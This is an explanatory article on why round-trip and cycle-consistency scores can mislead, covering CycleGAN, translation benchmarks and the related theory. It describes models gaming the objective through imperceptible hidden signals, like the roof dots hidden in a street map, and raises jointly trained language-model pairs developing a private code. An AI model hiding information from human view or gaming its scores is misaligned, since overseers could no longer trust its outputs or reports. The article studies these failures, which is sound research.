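# Why reconstruction and round-trip scores can mislead about the quality of generative models

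## What a round-trip score measures

A round-trip score measures how closely an item matches its original after one model converts it into another form and the same model or a second one converts it back. Researchers use such scores to train and evaluate generative models. The score does not measure the quality of the intermediate version, which is usually the one people want.

*CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) describes a system that turned an aerial photograph into a street map and then back into an aerial photograph. The two photographs were nearly identical. Even a pattern of black dots on a white roof came back, although the street map showed that area as solid gray. The photograph was not in the training data, so the system could not have memorized the dots. The street map must have contained them in a form the eye cannot see.

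In this example the model that draws the street map is the *forward map* ("map" in the mathematical sense, a rule that assigns an output to each input), and the model that restores the photograph is the *return map*. The street map is the *intermediate output*. The *round-trip score* is any measure of how closely the second photograph matches the first. With G for the forward map, F for the return map and x for the input:

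$$\text{score}(x) = \text{sim}(x, F(G(x)))$$

Here sim is a similarity measure, often on a scale where 1 means a perfect match. For images it can be as simple as the average difference between pixels. Documents need a more careful comparison. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) uses a separate comparison program for each type of document in its benchmark. The recipe program extracts the ingredients, steps and tips before comparing them, so writing 200 g of butter as 0.2 kg doesn't lower the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it considerably.

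The formula uses the intermediate output G(x) only as the input to F, and no term compares it with a correct street map. Laban and colleagues, who use round trips to test how well language models edit documents, acknowledge that, in their benchmark, a poor or trivial edit can score highly if it is easy to reverse, and a low score does not show which of the two steps went wrong. They treat the score as a measure of how much content survives a cycle of edits, not as a grade for any single edit.

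### Why evaluators use round trips

The usual way to grade a generated output is to compare it with a paired reference, a known correct output for the same input. But references are often expensive, and some tasks have no clear correct output. Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017) note in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* that references for artistic styles typically require an artist's work, and that turning a horse into a zebra has no well-defined correct result.

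A reviewer who knows the target form well can replace the reference, but such reviewers are hard to find for translation. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tests language models on translation into 29 languages, including Kinyarwanda and Dzongkha. Language models grade text least reliably in languages like these, which have little training text, and human annotators cannot keep up with a leaderboard that requires 2,900 translations for every new configuration. The tested model therefore translates each English sentence into the target language and back, and three small language models compare the resulting English with the original on a scale from 1 to 5.

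*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) adds a reason to use round-trip scores that applies especially to the strongest models. Grading a translation directly requires a judge more capable than the translator, and no such judge exists for a frontier model. A round-trip score requires only a comparison of two English paragraphs, which is easier.

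The method has spread to other fields for the same reason. *Evaluating Image Caption via Cycle-consistent Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) scores a caption by feeding it to an image generator and comparing the new image with the original, which removes the need for reference captions. The method also let Laban and colleagues cover 52 professional domains, from accounting to crystallography, without commissioning an expert solution to each task.

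### Training objective, benchmark score, spot check

Round-trip scores have three uses, and the risk differs between them. One is as a training objective, where each update changes the model's parameters to bring the returned item closer to the original. Training can therefore find and strengthen any shortcut that improves the score. *CycleCap* (2026) trains a captioning model with a reward that rises when an image generator can rebuild the photograph from the caption. The AI company Anthropic (2026) uses a round-trip objective to train a pair of language models that it calls a natural language autoencoder. One model turns an activation (a list of numbers from inside a language model) into a text description, and the other turns the description back into an activation. *CycleCap* keeps the image generator fixed, so only the captioning model learns. Anthropic trains both of its models together,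 which leaves more room for them to develop a private code.

A round-trip benchmark grades a finished model without changing it, so an elaborate code between the two steps is less likely to arise. The benchmark of Burkert and colleagues raises a different worry, because the same model performs both steps and may well have the same misunderstanding in both directions.

Lay people often spot-check a translation program by translating a text into a foreign language and back, assuming that a good program returns something very close to the original (van Zaanen and Zwarts, *Unsupervised measurement of translation quality using multi-engine, bi-directional translation*). Somers (2005), in *Round-Trip Translation*, calls the technique popular but questionable. Professionals use a stricter version. For consent forms in clinical trials, the Global Health Training Centre describes a procedure in which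 a separate translator, with no knowledge of the original, translates the form back.

The professional version spread because of survey research. In *Back-Translation for Cross-Cultural Research*, Brislin (1970) had 94 bilinguals at the University of Guam translate or back-translate six essays, to study how to judge whether a translation is equivalent to its source. Others had used back-translation before, but Coulthard (2013), in *Rethinking Back-Translation for the Cross-Cultural Adaptation of Health-Related Questionnaires*, credits Brislin's work with bringing the method to a wide audience. Zhu and colleagues cite the 1970 paper when they introduce the same idea for images.

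### How CycleGAN learns without pairs

Their system, CycleGAN, performs unpaired image translation, which means it learns to convert one kind of image into another from two separate collections, with no information about which images correspond. For the street-map task, Chu and colleagues trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and about 1,000 street maps.

CycleGAN has four neural networks. Two are generators. G converts photographs (domain X) into street maps (domain Y), and F does the reverse. The other two are discriminators. D_Y estimates whether a street map is real or generated, and D_X does the same for photographs. Training combines two kinds of loss, where a loss is a number that measures how badly a network is doing.

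The adversarial loss makes the outputs look right. For G and D_Y it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}(G, D_Y) = \mathbb{E}_{y}[\log D_Y(y)] + \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log(1 - D_Y(G(x)))]$$

where D_Y(y) is the discriminator's estimate, between 0 and 1, that y is a real street map, and 𝔼 stands for an average over the images of that domain. Training adjusts D_Y to make this quantity large, which happens when real street maps get values near 1 and generated ones get values near 0. It adjusts G to make the quantity small, which happens when generated street maps get values near 1. A matching loss applies to F and D_X. In their experiments Zhu and colleagues replaced the logarithms with squared errors, because training was then more stable.

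The adversarial loss alone does not tie an output to its input. If a generator has three photographs and their three correct street maps to match, it can assign one map to each photograph in six ways, and all six produce the same set of maps. A discriminator that receives only the maps cannot tell the correct assignment from the other five. More generally, Zhu and colleagues state that a large enough network can send the inputs to any random permutation of images in the target domain and still match that domain's distribution. They also found the adversarial loss hard to optimize by itself, as training often ended with a generator that gave the same output for every input.

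Their remedy is the *cycle-consistency loss*, which is the round-trip error in both directions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cyc}}(G, F) = \mathbb{E}_{x}[\|F(G(x)) - x\|_1] + \mathbb{E}_{y}[\|G(F(y)) - y\|_1]$$

The double bars with the subscript 1 denote the sum of the absolute differences between pixel values. One term starts from a photograph and returns to it, and the other starts from a street map. The full objective is

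$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}(G, D_Y) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}(F, D_X) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cyc}}(G, F)$$

where λ sets the weight of the round trip; Zhu and colleagues used λ = 10 throughout. A generator that sends every photograph to one and the same street map now incurs a large loss, because no return map can recover different photographs from identical street maps.

Zhu and colleagues point out that this design amounts to two autoencoders, networks that reproduce their own input after passing it through an intermediate representation. In CycleGAN, the adversarial loss pushes that representation to look like an image from the other domain. A realistic street map can still be the wrong one, because neither this loss nor the cycle-consistency loss compares it with the place it is supposed to show. D_Y scores overlapping patches of 70 by 70 pixels for realism without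 receiving the photograph the map was generated from. The cycle-consistency loss compares photographs with photographs and street maps with street maps.

To make up for this, the method relies on what Chu and colleagues call a "hope" that the generator will encode the photograph's content semantically, drawing a road where there is a road and a building where there is a building. But an aerial photograph contains far more information than a simplified map, as *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes in its account of the case, and one street map fits a vast number of photographs that differ in rooftop color or the position of trees. Drawing the map is therefore a *many-to-one task*, meaning that many inputs share one correct output. A correct street map omits the details that the cycle-consistency loss penalizes the system for failing to restore. *Topology-aware Pathological Consistency Matching for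 Weakly-Paired IHC Virtual Staining* (2026), which concerns computer-generated stains for tissue images, makes the related objection that cycle consistency assumes a strict one-to-one match between the two domains, which the available image pairs often do not fit.

The cycle-consistency objective is still in use. *Where the Cost Falls* (2026) credits CycleGAN with the dominant method for unpaired translation, but warns that cycle consistency preserves coarse structure while letting finer detail change. *L0-Norm-Based CycleGAN for Unpaired Brain CT-to-MR Synthesis* (2026) builds on the same loss to produce magnetic resonance images of the brain from CT scans, and states that the cycle-consistency term resolves the ambiguity about which output belongs to which input. That claim is too strong, because the term rewards translations that a return map can reverse, even when they are wrong.

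### Five shortcuts

A *shortcut* is a way to get a good round-trip score without producing an intermediate output that a human reviewer would accept. There are five main kinds.

A *hidden signal* is information about the input that the forward map puts where people do not notice it but the return map can recover it. The dots on the roof are a real example. A hypothetical one is a street map that shows a park in what looks like uniform green but makes the green one shade lighter wherever a tree stands.

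A *wrong pairing* is a consistent, reversible mapping that matches inputs to the wrong outputs. For example, a model that converts handwritten digits into printed ones might print every 3 as an 8 and every 8 as a 3, and the return map would swap them back. Zhu and colleagues saw similar behavior in CycleGAN, which sometimes swapped the labels for trees and buildings when it converted street photographs into label maps, which color each pixel by the type of object. It also often turned Monet's daytime paintings into photographs of sunsets, a mapping that may satisfy the adversarial and cycle-consistency losses equally well. They added a third loss for the paintings that penalizes a generator for altering an image already in its target domain, which helped preserve the colors. They thought that fixing the swapped labels might require some human labeling.

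A model can do well on a round trip by *copying the input unchanged* in both steps. It may return a recipe in cups and ounces when told to convert it to metric units, then return the same text when told to convert it back. Laban and colleagues acknowledge that such a model would get a perfect score on their benchmark, and they checked separately whether models attempted the edits. Partial copying is harder to spot. Coulthard recounts Brislin's warning that translators may carry the grammar of the source language into the translation, making it easy to translate back but worthless for questioning people who speak only the target language. When Zhu and colleagues trained CycleGAN to turn dogs into cats, it made only minimal changes. They suspected that its network design was better suited to changing color and texture than shape, so this case may reflect the network's limits more than a loophole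 in the score.

*Errors can cancel on the way back.* A model translates "the bank of the river" into French with *banque*, the word for a financial institution, and the return step turns *banque* back into "bank". By Coulthard's account, Brislin warned in 1970 that translators may share a rule that links the same non-equivalent words in both directions, such as *amigo* and "friend", and that a back-translator may make sense of a poor translation and so hide its faults. Laban and colleagues assume that the return step gives different results for different intermediate texts, and that a second error will almost never exactly undo the first. The French example breaks the first assumption without any second error, since *banque* and the correct word, *rive*, both come back as "bank". Burkert and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out such cancellation in their benchmark.

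*Invented detail* does not hurt the score when the return map ignores it. For example, if a caption for a photograph of a beach adds that it was taken on a June holiday in Portugal, the image generator can still draw the same beach. Laban and colleagues exclude a related case by forbidding edits that only append new text to a document, because the return step could delete the added text and the score would be the same whether that text was true or false.

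## What a perfect round trip leaves undetermined

The definition of the loss implies that a wrong pairing can get a perfect score, and that in a many-to-one task, a perfect score requires the intermediate output to contain information that a correct output would leave out.

### A shuffle that cancels itself

*Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle Homogeneous Space* (Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen, 2020) proved that CycleGAN's loss cannot rule out wrong pairings. The proof uses a *shuffle* (formally, a measure-preserving automorphism), which is a reversible rule φ that replaces inputs with other inputs and leaves the overall distribution unchanged. For example, if every view in a collection of car photographs is as common as its mirror image, mirroring each photograph is a shuffle.

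To make zero the best possible loss, they replace the adversarial losses with a divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero only when they are identical. Suppose that G and F reach a total loss of zero. The generated street maps then have exactly the distribution of real ones, the same holds for the photographs, and both round trips are exact, so F(G(x)) = x and G(F(y)) = y. Now build a second system from the same parts:

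$$G'(x) = G(\varphi(x)), \qquad F'(y) = \varphi^{-1}(F(y))$$

The new forward map swaps the photograph for another one and translates that one instead. The new return map translates back and then undoes the swap. The loss is still zero, because each of its four terms is still zero:

1. *The street maps look real.* φ(x) has the same distribution as x, so G(φ(x)) has the same distribution as G(x), which matches the real maps.
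2. *The photographs look real.* Undoing a shuffle is also a shuffle, so φ⁻¹(F(y)) has the same distribution as F(y).
3. *Photographs come back exactly.* F′(G′(x)) = φ⁻¹(F(G(φ(x)))) = φ⁻¹(φ(x)) = x.
4. *Street maps come back exactly.* G′(F′(y)) = G(φ(φ⁻¹(F(y)))) = G(F(y)) = y.

The two systems are different because if G(φ(x)) equaled G(x) for practically every x, applying F to both sides would give φ(x) = x, and φ would not move anything. So if G is the correct translator, then whenever φ moves a photograph, G′ assigns that photograph the street map of some other place, and G′ still gets a perfect score.

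*The Role of Minimal Complexity Functions in Unsupervised Learning of Semantic Mappings* (Galanti, Wolf and Benaim, 2017) makes the same point with a system that converts handbags into shoes of a similar style. The system could turn every striped bag into a checkered shoe and every checkered bag into a striped one. Both patterns would still appear among the shoes, and the return step would restore the original bag.

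Moriakov and colleagues also proved that, conversely, any two perfect solutions differ by exactly one shuffle. Translating a photograph with one system and then back with the other applies that shuffle. The number of perfect solutions therefore equals the number of shuffles, counting the one that leaves everything in place.

### Counting the perfect mappings

With three equally common symbols, as with the three photographs earlier, there are 3! = 6 pairings, and all six have zero total loss. With ten equally common symbols, there are 10! = 3,628,800 pairings, of which one is correct.

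Unequal frequencies reduce the number of perfect mappings. If the symbols have frequencies of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, any pairing except the correct one gives the outputs the wrong frequencies, so only one perfect mapping remains. With frequencies of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, two remain. In these examples, the adversarial loss eliminates wrong pairings by comparing frequencies, while the cycle-consistency loss eliminates none because every pairing is reversible.

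Real images usually vary continuously in object size, lighting and much else, and Moriakov and colleagues show that any distribution with a continuous part has infinitely many shuffles. On a line segment with uniform probability, for instance, a shuffle can exchange any two separate stretches of equal length. Such exchanges involve abrupt jumps that might be hard for a neural network to learn, but smooth shuffles also exist. Some image generators are reversible functions that turn Gaussian (bell-curve) noise into images. Rotating the noise leaves its distribution unchanged, so converting an image into noise, rotating the noise and converting it back is a smooth shuffle of the images.

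Shrestha and Fu (2024) show more generally, in *Towards Identifiable Unsupervised Domain Translation*, that a continuous shuffle exists whenever the probability density is continuous and positive throughout a region without holes. For a one-dimensional Gaussian with mean μ, one such shuffle is h(x) = 2μ − x, which reflects every value about the mean. So even if unequal class frequencies stop a network from exchanging whole classes, it can still mismatch images within a class.

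Other models share this problem with CycleGAN. Shrestha and Fu (2025), in *Diversified Flow Matching with Translation Identifiability*, show portraits that CycleGAN and two versions of flow matching turned into cartoons of unrelated people. Flow matching, a newer technique, moves each image along a continuous path into the other domain. The path can also be followed backward, so the round trip is exact apart from numerical error. Menier, Bucci and colleagues (2022), in *Continuous Methods*, note that infinitely many pairings satisfy CycleGAN's objective. They built a translator that is reversible by design and dropped the cycle-consistency loss. The reversible part of such a model returns its input exactly even before training, when its parameters are random, so its round-trip score carries no information about translation quality.

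### Permuted digits and mirrored brain scans

To test whether a network can learn a shuffle in practice, Moriakov and colleagues trained CycleGAN to translate MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, into itself. The obvious solution was to leave every image unchanged. A separate classifier labeled the outputs and showed that the network tended toward a fixed permutation of the digits, with short cycles such as turning 2s into 6s and 6s into 2s. The ten digits are about equally common in MNIST, so this is close to the example with ten symbols. The generator had no skip connections, which pass detail directly from input to output and would have made copying easier.

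Their second experiment used brain scans from the BRATS2015 dataset, translated between T1 and FLAIR, two kinds of magnetic resonance image with different contrast. A brain is roughly symmetric, so the researchers guessed that mirroring is close to a shuffle. They measured the loss for the network's outputs and for mirrored copies, and compared both with the paired references. For the comparison they used the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR):

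$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{\text{MAX}^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) compares the largest possible pixel value (MAX) with the average squared difference from the reference (MSE), and higher is better. Without an identity loss, mirroring raised the CycleGAN loss only from 0.83 to 1.01, although the images became much less accurate. PSNR fell from 23.8 to 15.4 dB for T1 to FLAIR, meaning about seven times the squared error, and from 26.2 to 15.6 dB in the other direction.

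This is weaker evidence than the digit experiment in one respect, because the researchers mirrored the outputs themselves and no network learned to do it. But Galanti and colleagues mention that DiscoGAN, a similar system with a round-trip loss, sometimes maps cars in one pose to cars in the mirrored pose.

### What the identity loss adds

The identity loss is the third loss that Zhu and colleagues added for paintings. Moriakov and colleagues analyze a slightly different version, which penalizes a translation for differing from its own input:

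$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ext}}(G,F) = \mathcal{L}(G,F) + \alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_x\|G(x)-x\| + \mathbb{E}_y\|F(y)-y\|\right)$$

Here α is the weight of the new term. A shuffle now usually has a cost, because the translation of a different image tends to resemble the input less. The brain scans illustrate this for translation from T1 to FLAIR:

| Identity weight α | Loss | Loss when mirrored | PSNR | PSNR when mirrored |
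|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 23.8 | 15.4 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 2.31 | 24.6 | 15.5 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 4.62 | 24.0 | 15.2 |
| 40 | 3.36 | 11.27 | 24.6 | 16.0 |

When the identity loss had a weight of 10 or 20, mirroring multiplied the loss by about five, so the identity loss did penalize this particular shuffle. But the accuracy of the unmirrored outputs barely improved.

T1 and FLAIR scans look fairly similar, however. For domains that differ more, Moriakov and colleagues derive a limit on how much a shuffle can cost:

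$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ext}}(G',F') \le \max(C,1)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ext}}(G,F) + 2\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_x\|\varphi(x)-x\|$$

C is the largest factor by which undoing the shuffle can stretch the distance between two images. Mirroring leaves distances unchanged, so its C is 1. When C is 1, the shuffled system's loss can exceed the original loss by at most the last term, which is twice the weight times the average distance the shuffle moves an image.

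The identity loss added by a shuffle can be noticeable when the two domains are similar, because a correct translation then changes little and has a small identity loss. When the domains are very different, even a correct translation has to change most of the image, so its own identity loss is large and the shuffle can add little by comparison. Raising α doesn't solve this, because a large weight pushes the network to leave its input unchanged. Moriakov and colleagues therefore advise against CycleGAN for critical tasks such as medical imaging when the domains differ substantially.

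The original version of the identity loss has a different limitation, which is that it tests the photograph-to-map generator only on street maps. If no image belongs to both domains, a flexible enough network can leave street maps unchanged and still turn every photograph into the wrong map.

In one of Shrestha and Fu's 2024 experiments, the identity loss made the results worse. They trained several systems to turn line drawings of shoes into photographs of shoes rotated by 90 degrees, and compared the results with paired references using LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look (lower is better). CycleGAN scored 0.43 without the identity loss and 0.65 with it. This is only one task, but it fits the warning about very different domains.

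### When the correct output holds less than the input

The perfect solutions discussed so far are all one-to-one, because exact reconstruction requires different inputs to have different outputs. But two aerial photographs that differ only in one tree have the same correct street map, and no reverse translator can recover both photographs from that map. The correct translator for a many-to-one task therefore cannot achieve a perfect round trip.

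A correct street map leaves out details of the photograph, so the return translator can only estimate them. To minimize the average absolute difference between pixels, it should give each pixel the median value across all the photographs that fit the map. The result may be a blur that resembles no real photograph. This conflict between accuracy and realism is known as the perception-distortion tradeoff. The cycle-consistency loss of a correct translator therefore stays above zero, and training can lower it further only by adding information to the street map.

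Zhu and colleagues observed that CycleGAN's reconstructions were often close to the originals for both training and test images, even when it translated between aerial photographs and street maps. But when many inputs map to the same output, a very close reconstruction is a reason to suspect the intermediate output.

A street map has plenty of room for the extra information. A color image of 256 by 256 pixels has three values per pixel, or 196,608 values. Each is normally a whole number from 0 to 255, and changing its last binary digit changes it by one, which the eye cannot detect. Storing one bit in each value gives 196,608 bits, or about 24 kilobytes. That is three bits per pixel, while an ordinary JPEG photograph often looks good at one or two. The image can hold even more during training, because the forward map passes its values to the return map without rounding them to whole numbers.

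Real street maps contain no such pattern, so the adversarial loss could in principle penalize it, but only if the discriminator responds to changes this small. The calculation gives the space available for a hidden signal, not how much of it a network uses. Experiments that disturb the street map before the return step provide the evidence that CycleGAN uses this space. Hidden signals can also arise in one-to-one tasks, where an exact return doesn't require them.

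### Cycle consistency as conditional entropy

Li, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *ALICE*, connect the cycle-consistency loss to *conditional entropy*, which measures how much uncertainty about one thing remains after observing another. For a photograph x and a street map y it is

$$H(x \mid y) = -\mathbb{E}[\log_2 p(x \mid y)]$$

where p(x | y) is the probability of the photograph given the map. With a base-2 logarithm the unit is the bit. If eight equally likely photographs fit every street map, the conditional entropy is 3 bits. It is zero only when the map fully determines the photograph.

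Li and colleagues proved that a probabilistic form of the cycle-consistency loss is an upper bound on this quantity:

$$H(x \mid y) \le -\mathbb{E}[\log_2 q(x \mid y)]$$

q(x | y) is the probability that the return map assigns to the original photograph. The two sides differ by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the return map's probabilities are from the true ones and is never negative. Pushing the loss toward zero therefore also pushes the conditional entropy toward zero. Zero is the right target for a one-to-one task, but in the example with eight photographs per map, the conditional entropy should be 3 bits, and reaching zero means encoding those 3 bits in the street map.

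Low conditional entropy doesn't imply a correct pairing either. Li and colleagues give an example with two equally likely items in each domain, x₁ and x₂ in one and y₁ and y₂ in the other. Let δ be the probability that the system links x₁ with y₁ and x₂ with y₂ rather than crosswise. Every value of δ produces the items in each domain in the right proportions. At δ = 0.5, the conditional entropy is 1 bit, and a round trip returns the original item only half the time. The entropy is zero and every round trip succeeds both at δ = 1 and at δ = 0, where every pair is crossed. Minimizing a loss based on conditional entropy therefore rules out the values in between but doesn't determine which extreme the system learns. Li and colleagues conclude that removing the ambiguity completely requires some paired samples.

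### Why networks often find the right pairing anyway

CycleGAN and similar systems often pair images sensibly. The theorem identifies the solutions that have zero loss, but not how likely training is to reach a wrong one. That likelihood depends on the network, the data and the course of training, so only experiments can establish it. Moriakov and colleagues reason that, since the loss doesn't prevent permutations like the ones they saw with digits, the network's architecture probably has a large influence.

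Galanti and colleagues had already suggested that the mapping people want is usually the simplest one that produces realistic outputs. They define a mapping's complexity as the number of layers in the shallowest network that can compute it. Most shuffles add complexity, so a network that is only just large enough for the task cannot learn them. Their simplest example maps one line segment onto another of the same length. Infinitely many mappings preserve the uniform distribution, but a network with a single hidden layer of two units can compute only two of them, one that keeps the order of the points and one that reverses it. Simplicity still doesn't distinguish the intended mapping from its mirror image in this example.

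The hypothesis predicts that extra layers should make the pairing worse, and experiments with DiscoGAN on photographs of faces support this. A face-recognition network measured how similar each output was to its input. In the task of turning blond hair black, similarity fell from 0.287 with six layers to 0.106 with ten. The measured distance between the outputs and real images of the target group also fell, from 0.214 to 0.097. The larger network therefore produced more convincing dark-haired people, but they looked less like the people in the inputs.

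They also trained networks with the adversarial loss alone. The outputs stayed closely related to the inputs for faces and for drawings of shoes, but not for handbags and shoes. This suggests that the architecture can sometimes keep outputs related to inputs, an effect usually credited to the round trip. However, Zhu and colleagues got substantially worse results on street scenes when they removed the cycle-consistency loss from CycleGAN.

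Galanti and colleagues searched directly for shuffles by training DiscoGAN to map a dataset to itself and rewarding it for changing the images. They found none in tests on faces, shoes, handbags and line drawings. Small networks left the images unchanged despite the reward, and somewhat larger ones changed only the background color. The largest learned other mappings, but these failed the round trip.

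The contrast with the permuted digits may come from the data. MNIST has ten separate classes of similar size that a network can swap whole, and faces have no such classes. But the search shows only that these networks didn't easily reach a shuffle, and one may still exist. The networks didn't find mirroring either, although mirroring a face is close to being a shuffle.

Assuming that the correct mapping is simple can also lead to the wrong answer. Menier and colleagues report that the approach of de Bézenac and colleagues (2021), which favors mappings that move images as little as possible, leads to sensible translations. But when the correct translation is a large change, such as a rotation, this preference could favor a wrong pairing.

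### Conditions that make the right mapping unique

Another approach is to add requirements until only one mapping satisfies them. In their 2024 paper, Shrestha and Fu sort both collections into groups by a trait the translation should preserve, such as hair color. A single mapping must then match the distributions in every group, so a shuffle is still allowed only if it preserves every group's distribution.

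Two Gaussian groups with the same spread and different means show why this helps. Reflection about the mean preserves either group by itself. A smooth, reversible shuffle h that preserves both would have to satisfy p₁(x) = p₁(h(x))·|h′(x)| and p₂(x) = p₂(h(x))·|h′(x)|, where p₁ and p₂ are the two densities and h′ is the derivative of h. Dividing one equation by the other gives

$$\frac{p_1(x)}{p_2(x)} = \frac{p_1(h(x))}{p_2(h(x))}$$

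For these Gaussians, the ratio either always rises or always falls along the line, so it never takes the same value twice. The only shuffle left is therefore the identity, h(x) = x.

The general condition is that, for any two separate regions of the input space, at least one group must have different probabilities in the two regions. Shrestha and Fu proved that the correct mapping is the only solution when this condition holds. More groups make the condition easier to meet. If any given pair of groups has at most a 0.5 chance of failing it, the probability of success is at least 50% with two groups (one pair) and over 98% with four groups (six pairs). They also proved that small violations cause only proportionally small errors.

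Shrestha and Fu measured realism and correct pairing separately in a test where the task was to turn each MNIST digit by 90 degrees. They measured realism by FID (Fréchet Inception Distance), which compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones; lower is better. CycleGAN without the identity loss had an FID of 16.11 and the new method had 16.07, so the two sets of outputs were about equally realistic. But CycleGAN often showed the wrong digit, and the LPIPS distance from the correct rotated digit was 0.34 for CycleGAN and 0.11 for the new method. The improvement required a group label for every training image, although for faces Shrestha and Fu obtained the labels automatically from CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

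*Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment* (Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues, 2026) replaces those labels with one known pair and the assumption that each input value affects only a few output values, in a pattern that makes it possible to tell the inputs' effects apart. Among the reversible mappings that match the distributions, the method looks for the one with the fewest such dependencies. This leaves a finite number of candidates, and a randomly chosen pair then rules out all the wrong ones with probability one. For example, the Gaussian reflection 2μ − x agrees with the correct mapping only at x = μ, and a random sample practically never falls exactly there.

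One pair was enough for the rotated digits, where the average error was 0.20, compared with 0.60 for CycleGAN. The drawings and rotated shoes took ten pairs. Shrestha and colleagues attribute the difference to imperfect optimization and to real images fitting the assumption only approximately. In a test on gene-activity data from single cells, a known pair helped meaningfully only when combined with the structural requirement. They have not yet worked out how errors in the known pairs would affect the result.

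These uniqueness theorems all assume that the correct mapping is reversible. Shrestha and Fu list this as a limitation in their 2024 paper, since the same content can have several correct translations. The assumption also excludes many-to-one tasks, such as turning aerial photographs into street maps. The methods search only among reversible translators, so they can't find the correct one for these tasks.

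## Experiments that disturb the translated image

Chu and colleagues tested which part of a street map the return step uses by changing the map slightly before translating it back and measuring how much the returned photograph changed. They presented the results at a 2017 workshop called "Machine Deception".

They trained CycleGAN for 500 epochs, or passes through the training images, on the aerial photographs and street maps described earlier. Like the dots on the white roof, details that were not visible in the street map reappeared for nearly every aerial photograph they tried. The same thing happened when they trained CycleGAN on other datasets.

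### Texture in areas that look blank

Zooming in on parts of a generated map that seemed to be one solid color showed that the pixel values varied a surprising amount. Adaptive histogram equalization, which stretches the contrast separately around each pixel, made the variation visible. If the values in an area run only from 200 to 204, for example, the method spreads those five levels over a much wider range. The processed map had a fine texture in areas that had looked empty.

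Almost any image shows some texture after this treatment, so they processed a real street map in the same way. The generated map had an extra fine texture that the real one lacked, so training against the discriminator had not removed it. But image generators can leave faint patterns for many reasons, and the texture's presence doesn't show that the return mapping uses it.

### Adding noise to the street map

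To test that, Chu and colleagues added random noise z to the generated map and measured the effect on the returned photograph. With G for the forward map and F for the return map, as before, their measure of sensitivity is

$$V = \mathbb{E}_{x,z}\,\|F(G(x)+z) - F(G(x))\|_1$$

The first term inside the bars is the photograph reconstructed from the disturbed map, and the second is the one reconstructed from the undisturbed map. V is zero if the noise makes no difference. They averaged V over 50 aerial photographs.

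The noise was Gaussian, with a standard deviation ε that sets its strength and a spatial correlation σ that sets how similar it is from one pixel to the next. V came close to its maximum as soon as ε reached 3/256, or about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Noise at that level typically changes a pixel by three levels out of 256, which people don't notice, and a road that differs from its surroundings by 50 levels stays just as clear. If the return map had relied mainly on roads and the outlines of buildings, such weak noise should have done little damage.

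Smooth noise had much less effect. V fell quickly to its minimum once σ reached 2. To see why, suppose that two neighboring pixels in a gray area have the values 200 and 202, and that this difference encodes a dot on a roof. Independent noise might add 3 to the first and subtract 2 from the second, giving 203 and 200, which reverses the difference. Smooth noise might add 3 to both, giving 203 and 205, which leaves the difference unchanged.

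JPEG compression destroyed the reconstruction. JPEG divides an image into small blocks, describes each block as a sum of coarse and fine patterns, and stores the fine patterns less precisely, so a faint one often rounds to zero. Saving the map in a lossless format should do much less damage, because rounding a pixel to the nearest whole level changes it by at most half a level.

The sensitivity to weak noise implies that the information is faint, and the tolerance of smooth noise implies that it is fine-grained. Chu and colleagues conclude that most of the information about the photograph is in a low-amplitude, high-frequency signal, meaning a faint one whose values change over very short distances.

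The noise results could also mean that the return map is fragile. Neural networks often perform badly on inputs unlike their training data, and this return map had not been trained on noisy street maps. Fragility alone can't explain how the dots came back, but it could make V large even if the noise did more than erase a code. The next experiment helps distinguish these explanations because it uses small changes that the forward map itself produces.

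### Two added trees

Chu and colleagues edited a tree onto a grass field in an aerial photograph x to make a second photograph, x′. In a third, x″, they put the tree in a different place. They translated all three and calculated how each tree had changed the street map:

$$\Delta' = G(x') - G(x), \qquad \Delta'' = G(x'') - G(x)$$

A correct street map doesn't show individual trees, so adding a tree to the photograph shouldn't change the map that a correct translator produces. In this experiment, two trees added separately each changed the map. Adding both changes to the original map and translating the result back produced a photograph with both trees and no unexpected artifacts. A network that was merely fragile would be unlikely to respond in such an orderly way.

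They suggest that the two encodings are small enough for the return map to respond to them almost linearly:

$$F(G(x) + \Delta' + \Delta'') \approx F(G(x)) + J\Delta' + J\Delta''$$

The matrix of derivatives J describes how much each pixel of the photograph changes when a pixel of the map changes slightly. If the approximation holds, each encoding adds its own tree independently of the other. The researchers also scaled the differences by various amounts and confirmed that the returned photograph changed roughly in proportion.

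However, the code depends on the rest of the image. When they added Δ′ to an entirely different map, the return step did not necessarily produce a tree, and it sometimes produced artifacts.

The encoding in Δ′ also extended surprisingly far beyond the place where Chu and colleagues had added the tree, but the tree still came back when they masked the distant pixels. *AI Finds A Way* locates the pattern of roof dots in the pixel noise of the gray patch that represents the roof. The masking result makes this plausible, since nearby pixels were enough to restore the tree, but Chu and colleagues did not report the same test for the dots.

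### A chosen photograph from almost any map

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered, usually too slightly for people to notice, to make a neural network give a wrong output. For instance, an attacker might change the pixels of a dog photograph by a few levels so that a classifier labels it a cat. Chu and colleagues tried the same kind of attack on the return map. They chose a target photograph x\* and searched for a street map that the return map would turn into it:

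$$y^* = \arg\min_{y} \|F(y) - x^*\|$$

The search started from an arbitrary street map. At each step, gradient descent calculated how each pixel affected the error and adjusted the pixels slightly to reduce it. For almost any starting map, adding a faint signal was enough to produce the chosen photograph, and the altered map looked the same as the original. The model could therefore turn a street map of one neighborhood into an aerial photograph of another.

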